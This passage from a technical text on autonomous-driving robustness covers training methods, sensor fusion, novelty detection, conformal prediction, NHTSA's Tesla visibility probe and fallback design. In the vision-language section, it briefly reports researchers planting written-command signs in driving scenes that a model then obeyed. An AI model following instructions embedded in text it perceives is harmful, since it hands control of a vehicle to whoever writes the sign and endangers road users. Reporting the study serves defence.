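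Engineers can also use prediction as a training exercise, without generating any scenes for the car to practise on. The idea is that a network has to learn how traffic behaves to predict it. In *EponaX*, Horizon Robotics' World Model Team (2026) trained a camera-based planner on about 35,000 hours of driving video. During training, the network also had to predict how the scene would look up to 20 seconds later, including the distance and type of objects. The team then switched off the prediction parts and ran only the planner in the car.

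The team then drove versions with different prediction ranges round a 20 km route in Shanghai, with a safety driver ready to intervene.

| Prediction range in training | Followed traffic lights correctly | Driver interventions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 76.2% | 23 |
| 1 to 10 seconds | 85.7% | 9 |
| 1 to 20 seconds | 95.2% | 5 |

Each version drove only one lap, and traffic varied between laps. If interventions were independent and two versions were equally good, a split of 23 to 5 in the expected direction would happen by chance about once in 2,000 times, and a split of 9 to 5 about once in five. So longer prediction probably helped, but the benefit of going from 10 to 20 seconds is uncertain.

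The same tests show how little a benchmark can reveal about driving. A planner that read only the network's last layer scored 90.2 on the main benchmark and needed 76 interventions on the road, while one that read all 28 layers scored 90.3 and needed 9. Another version received the car's current motion as an input, which raised its benchmark score slightly but increased interventions from 8 to 63. It tended to continue whatever it was already doing, a shortcut that works on recordings because cars mostly continue as they are.

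The finished system drove about 240 km over four routes and needed 64 interventions, 12 of them for safety. That is about 5 safety interventions per 100 km overall, but 10.3 on the worst route. The system is far from driverless operation, but the result is useful because it was measured on real roads.

Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Keep or Roll Back?*, ran a smaller but better controlled road test. They compared two published versions of a planner, one trained to imitate human driving and one trained further to raise its score in a simulator, which went from 0.861 to 0.904. Both versions drove an electric van towards a left-hand curve at up to 4 metres per second. The runs were done in pairs and in random order, and the safety driver didn't know which version was driving. The version with extra training got further in all six pairs, by 10.4 metres on average. If the versions were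 equal, six out of six would happen by chance once in 64 times. The extra training therefore helped on the road as well as in the simulator, but neither version ever completed the curve.

In simulation, Huang and colleagues also found that repeated self-improvement can make driving planners worse on new scenes. They let planners generate 20 possible paths per scene, had another model pick the best, and retrained the planners on those choices. In one set of runs, scores rose by about 0.05 on the loop's own test scenes but fell by 0.075 to 0.107 in Boston, a city the planners hadn't trained on. Scores also fell by most of that amount on new recordings from the training cities. By contrast, when a planner that had started with little data learned from 20,000 new frames of human driving, its score in Boston rose by 0.029 to 0.043. A team that retrains a model on its own output therefore needs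 a test set that isn't used in the training loop.

### Augmentation and adversarial training

Augmentation means training on altered copies of the data, such as images that are darker, blurred or tilted. It requires few extra resources and works well when the alterations resemble the inputs the system will receive in use. AugMix, which Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2020, blends several random alterations of each image. On a standard set of small photographs with artificial corruptions, it cut one network's error rate from about 27% to 11%.

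Augmentation assumes that the alteration doesn't change the right answer. Mirroring a photograph of a cat is harmless, but mirroring a road sign can turn "keep left" into "keep right". Training on one alteration also often fails to help with others. Geirhos and colleagues (2018) trained networks on one kind of visual noise and found that they could outperform people on it but did badly on another kind that looked much the same.

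Adversarial training implements the minimax formula from the previous section. For each batch of images, an attack program searches for small changes that raise the loss, and the network then trains on the changed images. With a seven-step attack, each training update takes about eight times as much computation.

Adversarial training can also lower ordinary accuracy. In Madry and colleagues' 2018 experiments, an ordinary network classified 95.2% of unaltered small photographs correctly but only 3.5% under attack. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack to 45.8% but lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs to 87.3%. One explanation is that some patterns are useful for classification but easy for an attacker to change, and adversarial training stops the network from using them. The loss of accuracy has since shrunk. Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) reached about 94% on unaltered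 images and 74% under attack, with a much larger network and a great many generated training images.

Yin and colleagues (2019) found that adversarial training made image classifiers better at handling noise and blur but worse in fog and low contrast. A driving team that mainly worries about weather could therefore make its system less robust with this training. Adversarial training makes more sense for a part that attackers are likely to target, such as a sign reader.

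### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a rare condition has little influence on the result. Distributionally robust optimisation instead minimises the loss under the worst mix of conditions from a chosen set. In its group version, the objective is

min over θ of [ max over groups g of the average loss in group g ],

where θ again stands for the model's parameters.

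Suppose a team has two pedestrian detectors, and 95% of its data comes from dry conditions and 5% from wet. If the loss is the miss rate, the two objectives lead the team to choose different detectors.

| Detector | Misses when dry | Misses when wet | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 30% | 3.4% | 30% |
| B | 4% | 10% | 4.3% | 10% |

A has the lower average loss, and B has the lower worst-group loss. B misses twice as many people as A in dry weather, which is a real drawback. If more than about 9% of the driving were wet, B would also have the lower average loss.

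During training, the program keeps a weight for each group and multiplies it by exp(η × loss), where η sets how fast the weights change, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. If both groups start at 50%, η is 1, and the loss is 0.30 for the wet group and 0.02 for the other, the wet group's weight rises to 57% after one step. Wet scenes then count for more in the network's training until their loss comes down.

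Sagawa and colleagues introduced this version in 2020 and found that it did little by itself for large networks. Such a network can memorise its training data, which brings the loss close to zero in every group and leaves no worst group to improve. With strong limits on memorisation, accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds, the bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, rose from 60% to about 85%. Idrissi and colleagues (2022) later got competitive results just by balancing how often each group appeared in training, which is easier and worth trying first.

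Both methods need someone to define the groups, so neither protects a group that nobody thought of. A model can also perform badly on a group for reasons that training can't fix. If mud covers the lens in some of the images, the system needs a lens cleaner. Worst-group training may instead reduce performance everywhere else for the sake of images in which nothing is visible.

### Learning across domains

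Domain generalisation methods train a model on data from several sources, such as several cities, to find patterns that hold in all of them. Researchers hope these patterns will also hold in a new city. They have proposed dozens of such methods and usually reported gains over ordinary training.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021) compared many methods for training models to handle new domains. They tested them on seven image datasets, using the same network and the same amount of tuning for each method, and didn't use the new domain to choose settings. On average, no method beat carefully tuned ordinary training by more than about one percentage point. The gains reported earlier seem to have come largely from weak baselines and uneven tuning.

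Later work is a little more encouraging. Cha and colleagues (2021) averaged a network's parameters over many points in training and gained about three points over ordinary training on five of the collections. The benchmarks may also be unfair to methods designed to remove shortcuts, because many benchmarks leave out the shifts that make shortcuts harmful, as the previous section described. So the comparison doesn't show that these methods never work, but a team should still require a new method to beat well-tuned ordinary training on the team's own data.

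Some differences between places, such as whether cars may turn right on red, also call for different behaviour, so no single rule works everywhere. In their paper on scaling automated driving across countries, Ullrich and colleagues propose training a general model, then adapting it to each country's rules and customs and finally to each type of vehicle. The adaptation needs data from the new place, whereas domain generalisation is meant to work without any. Their proposal is a concept with no measured results, but the distinction between generalisation and adaptation is sound. A team should aim for one model that copes with rain everywhere and a separate adjustment for each set of traffic rules.

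### Pretrained vision-language models

A vision-language model learns from huge numbers of images and texts, mostly from the web. Developers can train it further to output a driving path, which makes it a vision-language-action model. This approach is attractive because the model may already recognise things that never appeared in the driving data, such as a mattress or a man in a dinosaur costume. The approach assumes that knowledge from the web carries over to steering and braking.

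*Alpamayo-R1* (NVIDIA, 2025) trained a driving model to write a short explanation linking what it sees to what it will do, and then produce a path. The model planned up to 12% more accurately on difficult cases than a version that produced only the path. In simulation, the car left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters. NVIDIA also drove the model in a city and measured a delay of 99 milliseconds from input to plan, during which a car at 65 mph travels about 2.9 metres. The road tests show the model is fast enough to use, but the evidence on rare events comes from simulation.

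Written explanations add a new kind of failure, because an explanation may not match the car's path. NVIDIA used further training to improve the agreement between the two by 37%. An engineer who reads "slowing for the cyclist" in a log still has to check that the car slowed.

The model may also make little use of the camera. In *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?*, He, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a three-billion-parameter model that received a front image and a text description of the car's recent movement. When they removed the image, the model's path error on recordings rose by only 7.1%, from 0.311 to 0.333 metres. In an interactive simulator, its safety score fell by 14.6%. A developer who looked only at the recordings might not notice how little the model used the camera.

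The model was also weak to begin with, colliding in 76.6% of the dangerous simulator scenarios with the image and 79.3% without it. Very blurred images were worse than none, with collisions in 85% of scenarios. One way of scrambling the image raised the safety score by 8%, so small differences in these results may not mean much. He and colleagues tested only one model, and stronger ones may use images better. Still, the check takes little effort, and any team using such a model should run it.

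A model that reads text in a scene can also follow text it should ignore. Burbano and colleagues (2025) put signs with written commands into driving scenes and got a vision-language model to obey them. Older sign-recognition systems could mistake one sign for another, but they couldn't follow written commands.

### Cameras, radar and lidar

No amount of training can recover something that the sensors didn't record.

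| Sensor | Good at | Fails in |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Colour, text, traffic lights, fine detail | Darkness, glare, fog, dirt on the lens |
| Radar | Distance and relative speed, in darkness, rain and fog | Fine detail, telling a stopped car from a bridge or sign behind it |
| Lidar | Precise distance and shape, by day or night | Thick fog, heavy snow and spray, which scatter the laser |

Fusion combines the sensors' data. Some systems detect objects with each sensor separately and then match the results, while others feed all the data into one network. For a single measurement, a standard method weights each sensor by 1/σ², where σ is its typical error. If a camera puts a car at 44 metres with a typical error of 4, and radar puts it at 40 metres with a typical error of 1, the combined estimate is

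(44/16 + 40/1) / (1/16 + 1/1) ≈ 40.2 metres,

with a typical error of 0.97 metres. This works only if the errors are independent and the software knows how large they are. If fog raises the camera's error to 20 metres and the software still assumes 4, the camera gets 25 times the weight it should.

A fused system can also depend too heavily on one sensor. Liang and colleagues (2022) found that several fusion models lost much of their accuracy when lidar data went missing, even though the cameras still worked, because the models used lidar to locate the relevant parts of the image. Training with one sensor's data randomly removed can reduce this dependence.

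Extra sensors help most when they fail at different times. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 1 pedestrian in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both miss the same person with probability

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001, or 1 in a million.

Now suppose that all the misses happen in thick fog, which affects 1% of encounters, and that each sensor misses 10% of people in it. Each still misses 1 in 1,000 overall, but the chance that both miss is

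0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

That is a hundred times worse, although neither sensor affects the other. In general, if each sensor misses with probability p and the correlation between their failures is ρ,

P(both miss) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p).

The correlation in the fog example is only about 0.1. A company that tests its sensors separately and multiplies the results can therefore greatly overstate the system's safety. Replacing the lidar with radar, which works better in fog, would help more than adding a second lidar.

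Sensors can share a failure through the software too. Uber's test car in Tempe had cameras, radar and lidar, but the failure was in the software that interpreted their data, so a fourth kind of sensor would probably have made no difference. (Backup controllers have the same weakness if they share software with the main one.)

### The camera-only dispute

Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021 and has never sold cars with lidar for driving. The sixth generation of Waymo's system, announced in 2024, has 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars.

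Supporters of camera-only self-driving point out that people drive mainly by sight, on roads designed for sight. Every system needs cameras anyway to read signs and traffic lights, and neural networks can estimate distance from images. Cameras are cheap enough to put in millions of cars, which can then record rare events that a small fleet would take years to encounter. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, also argues that disagreement between sensors is dangerous because the software has to decide which one to rely on.

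Musk's point about disagreement has some basis. If a car brakes whenever either of two sensors reports an obstacle, it misses fewer obstacles but has nearly as many false alarms as the two sensors combined. If it brakes only when both agree, it has fewer false alarms but misses anything that either sensor misses. Karpathy said in 2021 that Tesla's older radar had caused needless braking near bridges. But software can also use a disagreement as a warning that something may be wrong, which it can't do in a car with only one type of sensor.

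Recent benchmarks give some support to using cameras without lidar. In *EponaX*'s comparison on a benchmark of recorded driving, the camera-only planner scored 91.9, while two older planners that also used lidar scored 84.0 and 88.1. But the planners differ in much more than their sensors, and the Shanghai tests showed that scores on this benchmark can be very poor predictors of behaviour on the road.

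The argument for using several kinds of sensors is that cameras work poorly in some conditions. At night, lidar measures the distance to an unlit pedestrian directly, while a camera system has to infer it from a dark image. The comparison with human drivers is weak support for relying on cameras, because people also crash in the dark and in fog, and a driverless car has nobody to take over when its cameras can't see. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into four crashes of Teslas using Full Self-Driving in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. The four crashes alone can't show that other sensors would have prevented them. Radar might well have helped in fog or dust, though lidar might not have.

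Nobody has published the test that would settle the matter, which would compare the same cars with and without the extra sensors, using equally well-developed software, in both good and bad conditions. Until someone does, the multi-sensor case is stronger for driverless cars that operate at night and in bad weather, because its main claim follows from how the sensors work. The camera-only case is more reasonable for a system restricted to good visibility, or for one with an attentive driver, although drivers often aren't attentive. Cheaper lidar weakens the cost argument against extra sensors, but not the argument that sensors can disagree with each other.

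## Noticing unfamiliar conditions during operation

Even with better training and extra sensors, a system will handle some conditions badly, so it also has to detect those conditions while it is running. Out-of-distribution detection is the general name for methods that flag inputs unlike a model's training data. In response to a flag, a driverless car can slow down, and a driver-assistance system can warn the driver. The model's own confidence is the obvious signal to use, because most models already produce it.

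### Why confidence is a poor alarm

A classifier computes a raw score z for each kind of object it knows, then turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function,

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

The model's probabilities always add up to 1 across the known kinds, so it cannot assign any probability to "none of these". Suppose a detector that can label objects only as cars, pedestrians or cyclists is shown a horse, and the horse scores 5 as a cyclist, 1 as a pedestrian and 0 as a car. The model then gives a 98% probability to "cyclist". This means only that the horse looks more like a cyclist than like a pedestrian or a car, and it may not look much like any of them.

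Many networks are overconfident even on familiar data. Guo and colleagues (2017) measured an average gap of about 16.5 percentage points between confidence and accuracy in a network that sorted small photographs into 100 categories. They cut the gap to about 1.3 points by dividing all the raw scores by one number tuned on held-out images. But this correction depends on later images resembling the held-out ones. Ovadia and colleagues (2019) found that it worked less well the more heavily they corrupted the images.

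A network's confidence can rise as inputs become less like its training data. Hein and colleagues (2019) proved this for ReLU networks, a very common type that computes with straight-line pieces. If an input keeps moving away from the training data in one direction, it eventually stays on a single piece, where the gaps between class scores usually grow in proportion to the distance. If the gap between two classes grows by 0.5 per unit, confidence is 73% at a distance of 2 and 99.995% at 20. Camera pixels have a maximum brightness, so a real image can move only a limited distance from the training data, and the proof doesn't show how often this problem would occur in a car.

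### Four detectors

Most detectors compute one number for each input and flag the input when that number crosses a threshold. The simplest detector flags inputs with a low maximum softmax probability, max p_i, which is the probability the model assigns to its top class. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2017) found that this value tended to be lower for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones. The method needs no extra training and little computation, but it would miss an unfamiliar input that the model classifies with high confidence, such as a horse classified at 98%.

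The energy score uses the raw scores before softmax turns them into probabilities:

E = −log Σ_i exp(z_i).

Familiar objects tend to get large raw scores and therefore low energy. Suppose one object scores 9, 4 and 1, and another scores 6, 1 and −2. The gaps between the scores are identical, so softmax gives both objects a top probability of 99.3%. Their energies are about −9 and −6, so the detector treats the second object as less familiar. Liu and colleagues (2020) tested this on a network trained on ten kinds of image. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, using energy instead of softmax cut the average share of unfamiliar images wrongly accepted from 51% to 33%, which is still high.

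Other detectors measure distance in feature space. A network's later layers describe each image by a list of numbers, its features h. Engineers compute the average features μ_c of each class c in the training data, and a matrix Σ that records how the features normally vary. The detector then measures the distance to the nearest class,

d = min over c of √[(h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)].

The matrix gives more weight to differences in directions where the features vary little. Suppose pedestrians have two unrelated features with averages of 2 and 5 and typical spreads of 0.5 and 2. An object at (4, 5) is 2/0.5 = 4 spreads from the average, while one at (2, 8) is only 3/2 = 1.5 spreads away, although its raw distance is larger (3 rather than 2). If the network has learned features that leave out whatever makes an object unusual, the method will score that object as ordinary.

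An ensemble is a group of networks that engineers train separately, usually from different random starting points. The networks should agree on familiar inputs because the training data taught them all the same answers, and they have more freedom to differ elsewhere. One measure of their disagreement is

disagreement = H(average of the predictions) − average of H(each prediction),

where H(p) = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i measures how spread out a prediction is. If five networks all give a blurry shape a 50% chance of being a pedestrian, both terms equal 1 and the disagreement is zero. The image is ambiguous, but the networks agree that it is. If three networks are certain that it is a pedestrian and two are certain that it isn't, the disagreement is 0.97. Ovadia and colleagues found that ensembles gave the most reliable confidence under most of the shifts they tried. However, five networks need about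 five times the computation, and because they share training data they can all be confidently wrong about the same thing.

Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared dozens of detection methods on image benchmarks and found that no single method was consistently best. A team therefore has to test detectors on its own data and needs a way to score them.

### How researchers score detectors

The usual score is AUROC, the area under a curve that plots detections against false alarms at every threshold. It equals the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen unfamiliar input as more unusual than a randomly chosen familiar one. A score of 50% is no better than guessing, and 100% is perfect.

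A car has to use one threshold, so researchers also report the share of familiar inputs that cause an alarm when the detector catches 95% of unfamiliar ones. They often call this FPR95. Many papers swap the two groups, so their FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs the detector misses when it accepts 95% of familiar ones. Liu and colleagues report this second version. A buyer comparing two detectors needs to check which version each seller used.

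An impressive AUROC can hide a high false-alarm rate. Suppose the detector's scores follow bell curves of equal width for familiar and unfamiliar inputs, with their centres s widths apart. Then

AUROC = Φ(s/√2) and false alarms at 95% detection = Φ(1.645 − s),

where Φ is the normal distribution function. An AUROC of 95% corresponds to a false-alarm rate of about 25%. Getting false alarms down to 5% takes an AUROC of 99%.

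Test results also depend a lot on which unfamiliar inputs are chosen. Telling street scenes from handwritten digits is easy, while telling ordinary vans from an unusual kind of van is much harder and closer to what a car must do.

### What false alarms do to a moving car

Even a 5% false-alarm rate is far too high when unfamiliar scenes are rare. Suppose 1 scene in 10,000 is novel. In a million scenes, 100 are novel and the detector catches 95 of them. It also raises false alarms on 5% of the 999,900 familiar scenes, or 49,995 times. The chance that an alarm is right is

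95 / (95 + 49,995) ≈ 0.0019,

or about once in 530 alarms. AUROC doesn't reveal this, because it takes no account of how rare novel scenes are.

If the car checks one scene per second, it gets 180 false alarms an hour, or one every 20 seconds on average. A car that stopped at every alarm would hardly move, and each needless stop would risk a rear-end collision. A driver who received warnings from the same detector would learn to ignore them.

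The team could raise the threshold to allow only one false stop in 100 hours, which requires a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 360,000. If the scores follow the same bell curves as before, the detector would then catch only about 11% of novel scenes.

Waiting for three alarms in a row reduces false alarms, but by less than it would if errors in successive scenes were independent. Independent errors would give a false-alarm rate of 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000, and the detector would still catch 86% of novel events lasting that long. In practice, an odd shadow that confuses the detector in one scene is usually still there a second later. Waiting for the third alarm also takes two more seconds, during which a car at 65 mph covers 58 metres. A novelty alarm therefore works better as a prompt for mild caution than as an order to stop.

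### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, makes a model give a set of possible answers and enlarges the set when the model is unsure. Engineers first set aside a calibration set of n labelled examples that they didn't use for training. For each example they compute

score = 1 − (probability the model gave to the right answer).

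They then choose an acceptable miss rate α, sort the scores from smallest to largest, and use the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold q. The set for a new object contains every label whose score would be q or less.

With 999 examples and a miss rate of 5%, the threshold is the 950th smallest score. Suppose that score is 0.85. The set then includes every label with a probability of at least 15%. If the model gives an object a 60% chance of being a pedestrian, 30% of being a cyclist and 10% of being a sign, the set is {pedestrian, cyclist}, and the planner has to allow for both.

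The set is guaranteed to contain the right answer with probability at least 1 − α. This holds because a new example from the same source is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 1,000 scores, so its score is among the lowest 950 at least 95% of the time. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, but a poor model produces larger sets, which are less useful. A set that contains every label always includes the right answer but doesn't help identify it.

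This guarantee is an average over all conditions. Suppose 5% of the calibration scenes are wet, and the sets contain the right answer in 97% of dry scenes but only 57% of wet ones. The overall coverage is

0.95 × 97% + 0.05 × 57% = 95%.

If the car moves to a city where half the scenes are wet, coverage falls to 77%. The guarantee holds only when new scenes come from the same source as the calibration scenes, and they no longer do. Conformal prediction is therefore least dependable when the car meets unfamiliar conditions, unless engineers adjust the method.

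One repair is to calibrate each condition separately. A threshold based only on wet scenes restores 95% coverage in wet scenes, provided there are enough of them and the car knows that it is in one. Another, from Tibshirani and colleagues (2019), gives each calibration example a weight,

w(x) = how often x occurs now / how often it occurred in calibration.

In the wet city, a wet example gets a weight of 0.50/0.05 = 10 and a dry one gets 0.50/0.95 ≈ 0.53. This weighting works if the mix of inputs is the only thing that has changed and the team can estimate the new mix. It doesn't help with snow if the calibration data contained none, because the ratio would be infinite.

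Gibbs and Candès (2021) proposed adjusting the method during use. After each prediction, the program updates its working miss rate,

α_next = α_now + γ × (α_target − miss),

where "miss" is 1 if the set left out the right answer and 0 if it didn't. With a target of 5% and γ of 0.01, each miss lowers the working rate by 0.0095, which makes later sets larger, and each success raises it by 0.0005. Over a long run the share of misses approaches 5% however the data change. But the car has to learn the right answer soon afterwards. It can do this when predicting where a cyclist will be in three seconds, but often not when deciding what an object was. The long-run average also allows a cluster of misses just after conditions change, which is when a crash is most likely.

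Cauchois and colleagues (2024) instead enlarge the sets in advance to cover any shift up to a chosen size. Their method needs no feedback, but someone has to guess how large the shift will be, and a cautious guess produces large sets that may be of little use to a planner.

The same ranking idea can control a novelty detector's false alarms. For a new scene, the program computes

p = (1 + number of calibration scenes at least as strange) / (n + 1).

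An alarm set to go off whenever p is 0.05 or less will do so for at most 5% of familiar scenes. With n calibration scenes, the smallest possible p is 1/(n + 1), so meeting the earlier target of 1 false alarm in 360,000 would require about 360,000 calibration scenes. This method limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee that the detector will catch anything new.

### Strange inputs, impaired sensors and exceeded limits

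A car can run into three different problems that a single "unfamiliar" alarm would confuse.

| Problem | Example | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|
| Strange input | A horse in clear view on a mapped street | A novelty detector, such as energy or feature distance |
| Degraded sensor | Low sun hides an ordinary car | Image contrast, or comparison with another sensor |
| Outside the operational design domain | Rain at 12 mm per hour when the limit is 10 | A measurement compared with the written limit |

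Unfamiliar inputs, exceeded operating limits and software faults can each occur without the others. If a model was trained on many images of heavy rain, the scene may look familiar even though the rain exceeds the car's limit. A horse on a sunny day may be unfamiliar to the model, but the car can still be within its limits on weather and speed. Software faults can also be hard to spot. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a module that reports temperature in Celsius to a system that expects Fahrenheit. On a hot day, the system would interpret a reading of 30 as a light frost, and the value would seem ordinary.

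Hodge and colleagues also separate three reasons why a sign reader built for Europe might fail. A Chinese sign is outside its operational design domain, and the remedy is to keep the car in Europe. A rare European sign is inside the domain, but the training data may contain too few examples, and the remedy is to collect more images. The model may also have failed to learn some other sign because of how engineers trained it, and the remedy is to retrain it. A detector that looks for differences from the training data has a fair chance of flagging the Chinese sign and the rare one, but it may well miss the badly learned sign because images like it were in the training data.

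Noticing unfamiliar conditions matters for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The argument holds only inside the system's domain, so Hodge and colleagues treat monitoring as part of the evidence that the system will stay safe in service. They want developers to log violations of the safety requirements, because violations can invalidate the argument, and to decide before release how to respond to alerts. Detection achieves little without a suitable response. Waymo's car in San Antonio, for example, detected the floodwater and still drove into it.

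### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

NHTSA is investigating whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) detects when its cameras have poor visibility. Tesla added software to detect degraded visibility when it began dropping radar. The investigation began in October 2024 with four crashes and became an engineering analysis (EA26002) on 18 March 2026. TTNews reported that this stage could provide the basis for a recall.

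NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, up from about 2.41 million at the earlier stage. It lists nine crashes, with one death and one injury. NHTSA is also looking at six more recent incidents that may be related.

NHTSA has preliminarily found that, in the crashes it reviewed, Tesla's FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. NHTSA found further crashes of this kind in Tesla's responses, in which FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

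Glare and fog are not rare, so a better novelty detector might not have helped. Tesla's training data very probably include many images of low sun, and a familiar image can still show too little of the road. The useful check is whether the cameras could detect a vehicle ahead if one were there. A camera-only car has no other kind of sensor for comparison, so it has to assess visibility from the camera images alone.

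Nine crashes can't show how often the detection software fails, because nobody outside Tesla knows how many times it warned drivers correctly or how far they drove in such conditions. The count may also be too low, because Tesla described limits in its data and labelling that NHTSA thinks could have led to under-reporting.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, asks for much of the missing information, including monthly mileage by driving mode, the detector's thresholds, and its counts of correct alarms, false alarms and misses. It also asks which conditions the system can't recognise, and how long the system takes to recognise the others and alert the driver.

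Some of NHTSA's questions concern the trade-off between misses and false alarms. It asked what Tesla had changed since April 2023 to reduce needless braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes caused more misses. It also asked why a 2024 update turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A quieter alert makes sense if most alerts are false, but a driver who is looking away may need the sound.

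Tesla began work on an update to the detection software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. It told NHTSA that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. In March, NHTSA didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

Tesla also says it has solved glare. The document that closed the earlier stage, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), cites Tesla's statement on an April 2025 earnings call that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation. Musk said on the call that the software uses the camera sensor's direct readings and bypasses the usual image processing. This could well recover detail that the processing washes out. It is less likely to help in fog or dust, which scatter light before it reaches the camera. NHTSA has asked for Tesla's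 test results.

The letter quotes Musk's public reply to a post about FSD struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight: "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". A driver who believed this would have less reason to take over in fog. NHTSA wrote that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired the system, or that they were responsible for avoiding the hazard.

NHTSA also asks for everything related to a Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to what the company understood about the limits of cameras. The letter doesn't describe the document's contents, and the title alone is weak evidence that radar would have prevented these crashes.

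Tesla's 24 answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on photon counting, the radar document and needless braking. The detector's error counts were still due in August. They would help most in judging how well the software works, but the public may never see them. In March, Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) asked NHTSA to withhold information that Tesla had marked as confidential in its data on eight incidents. As of early December 2026, NHTSA does not appear to have announced a recall or closed the investigation.

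## Failing safely when the system cannot continue

Fallback is what a system does when it can no longer continue its task normally. A lift that develops a fault can stop between floors, which delays its passengers but doesn't hurt them. A self-driving car that detects thick fog or a blocked lens can't safely switch off while moving. At 65 mph it covers 29 metres every second, and it would roll on among other vehicles with nothing steering it. Its fallback therefore involves more driving, which can also go wrong.

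### Fail-safe, fail-operational and degraded operation

A fail-safe system goes into a harmless state when something breaks. Train brakes work this way, because air pressure holds them off and they engage if a hose bursts. A fail-operational system keeps working after a failure, usually because engineers have duplicated the failed part, as they do with an airliner's flight controls. A system in degraded operation keeps working with reduced ability, for example at a lower speed.

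A driverless car needs time to stop safely. Braking gently from 65 mph, at 3 metres per second squared, takes about ten seconds and 140 metres. Driving on to the next exit could take a minute or more. The steering, the brakes and enough of the sensors and computers to guide them must keep working until the car stops.

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that ran driverless taxis in San Francisco, graded its cars' malfunctions on a five-step scale. The scale appeared in the company's 2022 safety report and again in a crash investigation that Cruise filed with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024).

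| State | Condition of the car | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless malfunction | Works normally for the rest of the shift |
| 2 | Tolerable malfunction in a safety system | Finishes the trip, under tighter limits if necessary, and returns to the depot |
| 3 | Malfunction that puts driving ability at risk | Pulls over at the side of the road |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Backup slows the car gradually and steers it clear of places such as junctions |
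| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

The worse the malfunction, the fewer options the car has for where to stop. Stopping in a live lane is dangerous, but a car in state 5 has no safer option.

States 3 to 5 end in a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state that a vehicle enters to reduce risk when it cannot continue the trip. The word "minimal" is misleading. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) points out that SAE's J3016 standard requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not the lowest risk available. A car that stops across the exit of a fire station could meet the definition.

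### From the alarm to the call for help

Suppose a driverless taxi is on a freeway at night when spray coats its lidar, and a monitor raises an alarm. A supervised car would hand control to its driver, who might not be watching, but this car has to deal with the problem itself.

It first slows down until it can stop within the distance it can still see. If that distance is r, the car's reaction time is t and its braking is b, its speed v must satisfy

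v × t + v²/(2b) ≤ r.

With 60 metres of clear view, half a second to react and braking of 5 metres per second squared, the highest safe speed is about 22 metres per second, or 49 mph. Slowing much further would also be dangerous, because the traffic behind is travelling at 65 mph.

The car then chooses a stopping place. A rough way to compare the options is

risk = risk of getting there + risk per minute once stopped × minutes until help arrives.

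Suppose a self-driving car with poor sensors cannot continue its trip, and help will take 20 minutes to arrive. If the car stops in its lane, the risk of a crash is 1 in 100,000 while it stops and 1 in 10,000 for each minute it waits, or about 1 in 500 in total. If it moves to the hard shoulder, the risk is 1 in 2,000 on the way, because it must change lanes with poor sensors, but only 1 in 200,000 for each minute it waits. The total is about 1 in 1,700, so the shoulder is safer. If damaged steering raised the risk of changing lanes to 1 in 100, the car should stop in its lane. These numbers are invented, and a real car would have only rough estimates of the risks.

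After stopping, the car shifts into park, switches on its hazard lights and contacts remote staff, who can talk to the passengers and send a recovery crew.

### A simple checker for a complex controller

A fallback must also trigger when the driving software makes a bad decision without raising an alarm. The main planner in a modern car may be a neural network with billions of parameters, and nobody can prove that it will always choose a safe path. Engineers can add two simpler programs, a checker and a backup controller. Each time the network proposes a path, the checker tests whether the backup could still prevent a crash if it took over afterwards. If it could, the car follows the proposed path. Otherwise the backup takes over, typically by braking in its lane. Lui Sha and colleagues developed this design, called Simplex, in the 1990s.

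The safety argument depends on the checker and the backup, which are both small enough to analyse thoroughly, so the team can retrain the network without starting the proof again. But the checker has to switch to the backup early enough to prevent a crash. Switching when a crash is about a second away is useless if the backup needs three seconds to stop the vehicle, though switching too early will keep interrupting good driving.

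The checker therefore needs exact rules, such as those in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules from the company Mobileye. In *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, Hasuo (2022) explains that RSS is more about breaking safety down into conditions that a program can check than about how to drive.

### The safe following distance

The simplest RSS rule concerns one car following another along a single lane. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, start from the worst case they consider reasonable, in which the front car suddenly brakes hard and the rear car speeds up a little before it reacts. The smallest safe gap is

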